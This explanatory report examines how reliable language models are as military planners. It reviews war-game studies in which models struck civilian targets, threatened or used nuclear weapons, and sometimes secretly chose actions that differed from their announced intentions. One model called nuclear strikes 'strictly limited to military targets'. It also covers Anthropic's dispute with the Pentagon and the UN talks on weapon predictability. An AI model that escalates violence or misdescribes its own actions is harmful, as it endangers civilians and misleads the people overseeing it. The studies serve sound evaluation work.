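Maven's users can ask language models such as Anthropic's Claude to search and summarise documents, and the Pentagon also wants such models to draft plans and recommend actions. Recommendations are harder to test than target recognition, because nobody has a list of correct plans and a model may answer the same question differently each time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put questions about escalation in a crisis to eight models, five times each. All five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous warfare, partly because it thought the model could not do this reliably. The Pentagon then barred the company from defence work, and the resulting court case was still going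 on in November.

### How a language model differs from a target classifier

In March 2025 the Pentagon chose Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril to build Thunderforge, a planning system for its commands in the Pacific and Europe. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), Thunderforge's language models are meant to draft operation plans and orders and to play out alternative courses of action in simulated wars.

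A target classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model can write almost anything. It writes one word or word fragment at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next one, much as a classifier does for its labels. The software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each choice affects everything after it, so if the first sentence of a plan recommends a blockade, the rest will probably explain how to run one.

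If a model is 80 per cent likely to recommend a blockade and 20 per cent likely to recommend withdrawal, the chance that five attempts all agree is 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵, or about 33 per cent. Engineers can make the software always pick the most likely word, so that the answers mostly repeat, but this would only hide from the commander that the model had assigned some probability to withdrawal.

Small changes in a question can also change the answer. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An officer has no obvious way to know which wording or language produces better advice.

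Fluent writing makes these problems harder to notice. Unlike a classifier, which only outputs a label, a language model can support a poor recommendation with pages of orderly prose in the format of competent staff work. If asked the same question twice, it might argue confidently for a blockade the first time and for withdrawal the second, and a commander who saw only one answer would have no sign that the model could also produce the other. A model's written reasoning can also omit what determined its answer, so it may not explain the recommendation.

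### Plans without an answer key

Testers can measure reliability only if they can recognise success. With a classifier, they can check whether a vehicle it labelled a tank really was one. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, points out that they can't check a plan this way, even afterwards, because a plan can fail despite being the best one available or succeed despite faulty reasoning. Pfaff borrows a distinction from John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't.

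For mysteries, Pfaff would ask how well the whole team of people and machines fits its surroundings. This fit has three parts. Suppose an enemy moves bridging equipment towards a river. The team needs a picture that includes the equipment and makes it easy to notice (representation). It needs a plausible explanation, such as a planned crossing or a deception (inference). It needs to change that explanation if the next day's images contradict it (adaptation). Commanders would assess all three repeatedly and watch for signs that the team's understanding was starting to diverge from events.

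This describes the work of a good staff better than an accuracy score does, but Pfaff gives no way to measure fit or to decide how much is enough. The approach also depends on feedback. Pfaff compares a commander's trust in such a system to trust in one's own senses, and notes that a predator need only catch enough prey to survive. The comparison suits tasks where a failed attempt does little harm, but not a nuclear crisis, which may allow no second attempt, or a strike that could kill the wrong people.

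Testers can still measure ordinary reliability for many parts of a plan. They can check whether a model got the distances and fuel right, and whether the intelligence reports it cited exist. They can also check whether its forecasts are calibrated, as they would with a recogniser's confidence scores. Forecasts are harder to check in war, however, because a correct warning of an attack may lead a commander to send reinforcements that deter it, and the warning will then look false.

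### Models at war with each other

Researchers have mostly studied models' military judgement by having them play countries in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues established this approach in 2024 with a simulation of eight invented nations, using models that are now outdated, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

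Drinkall adapted the method to test whether language models follow the law of armed conflict. In each simulation, one model played all six nations for 14 turns. Each nation could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on five military targets, five civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five targets with both uses, such as a railway station. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

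| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

In each simulation, six nations can take up to 252 actions (three each on each of 14 turns), so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time. Picking actions at random would have produced about 42 strikes on civilian targets per simulation. The models had clearly learned to avoid them, but a human officer who recommended bombing a refugee camp even once would face serious consequences.

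The harm also grew as the simulations went on. Drinkall used past conflicts to estimate how many civilians each strike on a civilian or mixed-use target would kill. The average estimate rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a single-question test would have missed much of the problem.

These results show that the models could choose plainly unlawful strikes, but not reliably how often a model advising a military would recommend one. Half of the actions the models could choose from were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged violence. The models acted as governments, with no officer or lawyer to review their choices, and no people played the same game for comparison. Two of the three models also date from 2024.

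### Nuclear crises with a deadline

Payne (2026) tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*, running 21 games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised acts.

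Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

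GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent of its games against the others. In one case it described several nuclear strikes on the disputed territory as "strictly limited to military targets". Anyone who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious. A recognition system can likewise work well until the weather changes, but testers can list kinds of weather more easily than kinds of crisis.

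Payne's deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have caused part of the change. GPT-5.2 played only 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself. Each game also ended with a winner, which may have made concessions look like defeat. Payne relies heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning, which is weaker evidence than what they did.

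### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked models single questions, which allow far more repetition. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a real country and chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording to make 9,514 questions, shuffled the options each time and collected about 380,000 answers. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese systems.

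Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent. For 24 per cent of the escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies.

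Consistency was a poor sign of restraint. Gemini gave five matching answers to 72 per cent of the escalation questions, the highest share of any model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Some variation may help staff who want a model to suggest several options. It is more dangerous when they ask once and assume the model would give the same answer every time.

These models look much more restrained than Payne's, partly because the two studies measure nuclear use differently. A model that used nuclear weapons on 2 per cent of turns would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns. The rest of the gap could come from the pressure of a continuing conflict, the different choices on offer or, for Claude and Gemini, the use of different versions.

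It is therefore unclear whether newer models are safer advisers. No study has given the models of 2023 and 2026 the same test, and none of the studies discussed here covers the strongest models of late 2026. The evidence does show that some later models also tended to escalate, and that a model's behaviour in one format is a poor predictor of its behaviour in another.

Comparisons with people are even scarcer. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models are old too. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their questions, so nobody knows how often an officer would give the same advice if asked about the same crisis on five different days.

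### Anthropic's refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how their relationship with the company broke down. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two.

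In emails to Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and did not question the military's expertise. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would betray the purpose its founders created it for.

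When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. In the court's account of these talks, the Pentagon argued that the military should decide which lawful uses to make of the model, but did not argue that Claude was ready to run autonomous weapons.

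The government's position has some force, because a commander has to be able to predict whether a tool will be available as well as what it will do. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needs full access to any model inside its sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a conservative policy institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier who keeps control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

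But the argument is weaker in this case because Anthropic's limits were only terms in a contract. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude.

That lack of access also meant that Anthropic could not check the military's statement that people made the final decisions in the war with Iran. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision.

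### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic kept its two limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk". *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) describes this as a label the government normally keeps for hostile foreign entities. Days before the announcement, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without limits.

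Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in the company's favour and found that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic might interfere with Claude through a back door, and conceded that the model was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company, which concerns the supplier's sincerity and not the model's competence. The concession is also awkward for the Pentagon's other suppliers, because hidden errors of judgement are as hard to find in a black-box model as sabotage is.

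On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the second law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic, arguing that a lawful process would have made the Pentagon consider the specific risks of lethal autonomous weapons. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely. At last report, on 20 November, the court had not decided whether to grant one.

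Both courts ruled on the government's powers and did not have to decide how reliable Claude is. Excluding Claude doesn't resolve the question of reliability for the military, which can use other companies' models. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the Pentagon's close ties with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well.

### The case for using them anyway

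Supporters of these systems can fairly ask critics to compare the systems with real staffs, who get tired, overlook reports and become attached to their first idea. Over several years, nobody corrected the record that listed the Minab school as a military building. A model could read every file on a target overnight and list the contradictions, and an analyst could check each one against its source.

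If an enemy will move in six hours and a staff needs twelve to write a plan, a mediocre plan that a model writes in one hour may save more lives than a good one that arrives too late. Drinkall notes that China has made AI in military planning a national priority, so an army that waits until it is certain the models are reliable may have to fight one that already uses them. Models are also improving so quickly that a test of GPT-4o is a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

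This case is strongest for work that people can check, such as searching files, comparing reports and calculating supplies. It is weaker for decisions about escalation, where haste is dangerous. A rival's use of a model doesn't show that the model gives good advice, and if both sides rely on models, the models' tendencies could interact badly. In Payne's games, opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

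More capable models may not remove the danger either, because people check a machine less when it is usually right. Less checking might still be acceptable if the models' errors became rare enough.

The most useful evidence would come from giving the same exercise to many staffs and choosing at random which could use a model. Some staffs would start rested and others after 20 hours awake. Experienced commanders would then judge the plans without knowing which staffs had access to a model. The organisers could plant a false report or an unlawful option in some of the model's advice and count how many staffs noticed it. They would need to test the system the military uses, because its instructions, documents and tools may make it behave differently from the public version of the same model.

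Such a trial could show whether models improve ordinary planning, but it would be too small to measure how often rare disasters occur. As with a target recogniser, showing that grave errors occur less than once in 1,000 uses would take about 3,000 plans with no grave errors. Researchers can run a model that many times on its own, with different deadlines, countries and wordings, but they can't put thousands of human staffs through a day-long exercise.

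## The United Nations draft clause on predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons

Governments in Geneva spent three years discussing a rule requiring lethal autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The rule was much broader than Anthropic's attempt to restrict unreliable uses of its model through a contract. The governments met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a text. In September 2026 their expert group adopted a report that contained none of the four words. In November the members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, and left open whether it would be legally binding.

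### How the clause changed

The expert group had to agree on elements of a possible instrument without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a working draft as the talks went on. One version of the draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) required states to make sure that the people responsible for using such a weapon would find its effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, replaced this with a requirement that those people be able to anticipate and control the effects adequately, for example by limiting the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

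The earlier clause set a standard for the weapon, while the December clause concerned what its users could manage. A commander could have met the December standard with a poorly understood weapon by confining it to an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes. This is a sensible way to protect civilians, but it would not help anyone find out why the weapon had struck the wrong ship. Human Rights Watch called for the earlier clause to be restored, arguing that human control would not be meaningful without it.

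The words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" returned in paragraph 39(c) of the draft report of 7 July 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep them. In August the chair suggested removing the word "adequately" as ambiguous and requiring a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, to be predictable.

After a day of objections, the chair circulated another draft on 3 September. It dropped "explainable" and required weapons to be predictable and traceable and to work in an "adequately reliable manner". According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session, the United States asked to delete the rest of the clause, and Israel supported the request. Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru defended the clause.

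The members finished the report in a private session on the night of 4 September, so the public record doesn't show what anyone received in return for giving up the clause. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text removed all four terms, along with references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons.

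A weaker, related requirement survived. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair says the report's measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood". In December the draft had said "are understood". The chair changed this on 3 September because understanding is difficult to ensure, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning.

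The new wording is much easier to satisfy because it doesn't specify who has to understand the weapon. The US Army's testers, for example, understood Patriot's limitations before 2003, but the crews firing it did not.

### What the words would require of a learned weapon

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the morning session on 2 September, records Russia's complaint that it still did not know what the concepts meant or how anyone would apply them. Russia offered to help define them. Delegates from Nottingham University proposed definitions the next day. Suppose a state applied these definitions to a drone that uses a learned image recogniser to search an area for missile launchers and attack them.

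To make the drone traceable, its makers and users would have to record and keep its inputs, outputs and behaviour so that investigators could reconstruct an attack. Investigators would need the version of the model, its training data, the pictures the drone took and the orders its operators gave. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own memory, so it would have to transmit the record first, which is difficult when jamming cuts the radio link. The rule could therefore be expensive to follow for cheap one-way drones but easy for aircraft that return to base.

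Nottingham defines reliability as the probability that the weapon works correctly and has the effects its users anticipate. As with any learned recogniser, a state would need many tests to support a figure for this probability, and new tests whenever the model or the conditions changed.

Predictability means being able to anticipate how the drone will behave under foreseeable conditions of use. To do this, the commander would need both test results and knowledge of the search area.

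Explainability is the hardest of the four to define. Nottingham defined it as understanding the weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions. A good summary of test results might satisfy a loose reading, but a strict one would require somebody to explain why the recogniser labelled a particular lorry as a launcher, which current methods can't do dependably. Italy supported keeping the word because knowing how a system reaches an outcome helps people find its biases.

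Even supporters of the words did not all mean the same thing by them. Pakistan and Brazil wanted traceability so that investigators could hold people accountable. But according to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 2 September, the United Kingdom pointed out that engineers use the term for reconstructing how an AI system produced an output, not for tracing a weapon back to a responsible person. It thought "explainable" covered the idea and suggested dropping "traceable". The chair's next draft instead kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable".

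### What "adequately" leaves open

Türkiye wanted "adequately" restored because nobody can guarantee how a learning system will behave. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan also wanted a qualifier, and France added that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary. Norway thought the word unnecessary because nobody reading in good faith would take "predictable" to mean certain. Pakistan said it was not seeking absolute predictability. Both camps accepted that weapons would sometimes behave unexpectedly, so they were closer than the argument over the adverb suggests.

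They had not settled how often, or who would decide. Suppose two armies buy the same drone, which attacks the wrong vehicle once in 200 flights. One uses it against a column of tanks in a desert and calls it adequately reliable. The other considers using it over a road full of refugees, where 1,000 flights would mean about five wrongful attacks, and rejects it, and both could be right. A single permitted error rate for all weapons would be too strict in some places and too lax in others, so a flexible word has advantages.

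Australia suggested that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects lawful. This standard is useful, but a government that tests its own weapons in secret could call almost any result adequate. A future instrument could limit this by requiring each state, before using a weapon, to set an acceptable error rate and the conditions under which that rate applies.

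### Whether existing law is enough

Pakistan made the fullest case for the clause. It argued that a commander must judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful, and can do so only if the weapon's behaviour is foreseeable and consistent. If something goes wrong, it added, investigators need records and an explanation to establish who was responsible. The ICRC called the four properties "bridging concepts" between the law and the machine. It also cited a precedent within the CCW, the 1996 protocol on mines, which repeats general rules of war and then adds specific ones. Ireland, which called humanitarian law "a floor, not a ceiling", noted that these specific rules include engineering requirements.

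The United States replied that humanitarian law contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon. It would accept testing for reliability if the text tied this to the rules on attacks. Israel argued that the law requires attackers to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm with the information they have, and that requiring predictable effects might imply more certainty than the law does. India could work with "predictable" and "reliable" but not "traceable" and "explainable", which it said were not terms of humanitarian law and had no clear meaning for weapon design. China wanted to keep only "reliable", partly to avoid interfering in countries' domestic affairs. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

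The opponents are probably right that no such general duty exists. A gunner does not have to predict where every shell fragment will land. But this shows only that the clause would have added to existing law, as several of its supporters openly wanted, and its use of "should" made it a recommendation. Switzerland asked how a state could comply with the law if it could not anticipate a weapon's effects, for instance when assessing civilian harm. That is a strong argument for predictability but a weaker one for explainability, which forecasting doesn't always require.

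A delegate from Utrecht University argued that the draft would keep much of the clause's substance even without the four words. For example, a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate already covered predictability, and the paragraphs on testing covered reliability. The rest of the draft covered traceability least, so Utrecht proposed adding a duty to keep operational logs to the paragraph on investigating incidents. The next day's draft instead shortened that paragraph and removed its references to investigation and reporting. If the final text kept that change, the loss of traceability may have the largest practical effect.

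The ICRC and Human Rights Watch also want limits that would apply however well the weapons were engineered. Both would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would rule out targets such as a bus that soldiers have borrowed, which may be civilian again by the time of the strike. But a ban would also exclude any future weapon that proved better than soldiers at sparing civilians, if one were possible.

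### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The drafts extended such legal reviews to later modifications of autonomous weapons. This matters particularly for machine-learning models that developers often retrain.

Delegates disagreed about which changes should trigger a review. One draft referred to changes with a "substantial impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. New Zealand objected that a state might need a review to find out whether the impact was substantial. The United States proposed reviewing changes that could make a weapon unlawful or substantially alter the circumstances in which its use was lawful. Russia thought the whole provision redundant.

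New Zealand's point is hard to avoid when a model is retrained. An armed force could run the same tests on every version and send the results to a lawyer if they crossed a preset limit, though the tests might miss some changes.

The text still included legal reviews at the last formal session before adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which is not a party to the 1977 protocol, said that each state would conduct the reviews according to its own obligations.

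### The separate duty on automation bias

The December draft said that states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". On 3 September, "as feasible" replaced "as much as possible", which the United Kingdom and Switzerland feared weakened the clause. The United States disliked both phrases and suggested having no qualifier. The United Kingdom agreed, and the chair declared the phrase "out of the window". Removing the qualifier arguably made the clause stronger than either earlier version, although the word "should" meant it was still a recommendation.

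The United States had also proposed limiting the clause to automation bias that might increase the risk to civilians. That limit would fit the purpose of humanitarian law, but it would exclude cases like the Patriot shootdowns, in which crews killed allied airmen because they trusted a computer.

A larger gap is that the drafts covered only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. Automation bias can affect the decision to activate such a weapon or not to stop it. Lavender and Maven are decision-support systems, so they fell outside the drafts' definition. The clause would not have applied to the work of an officer approving names from a list, who has many more opportunities to trust software too much.

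### What the Pentagon requires of itself

The United States already applies many of these ideas to its own weapons. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires realistic tests, including against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and further testing after changes to a system. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface and see the system's status. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. The directive exempts some defensive systems from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive also applies the department's AI principles, which include "traceable" and "reliable".

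The directive sets out procedures, whereas paragraph 39(c) named properties such as explainability. An auditor can establish whether a test took place more easily than whether a weapon is explainable, but a weapon can pass every required step and still fail in use. Foreign governments have no right to inspect the results, and the department can change its directive without their consent. American officials could therefore value these safeguards at home and still resist making them an international standard.

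### The Review Conference in November

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were members of the CCW. Those 70 make up about 55 per cent of its 128 members, enough for a majority vote but not for consensus.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the conference weakened its text over five days. A clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, 21 November, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate",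 and by half past three the text contained neither.

Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International and clearly favours a treaty. The headline blames both countries, but the specific objections reported from the final hours came from Russia. The outcome also gave every other member a veto over what the instrument will contain and whether it will be binding.

The four words could return, since Ireland and other supporters regard the September elements as a starting point. Restoring them within the CCW would require the consent of the governments that opposed them. States that want stronger rules could negotiate elsewhere, as states did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel mines a year after the CCW had only restricted them. A separate treaty could include the whole clause, but it would not bind countries that refused to join. The United States, Russia and China have not joined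 the mine ban.
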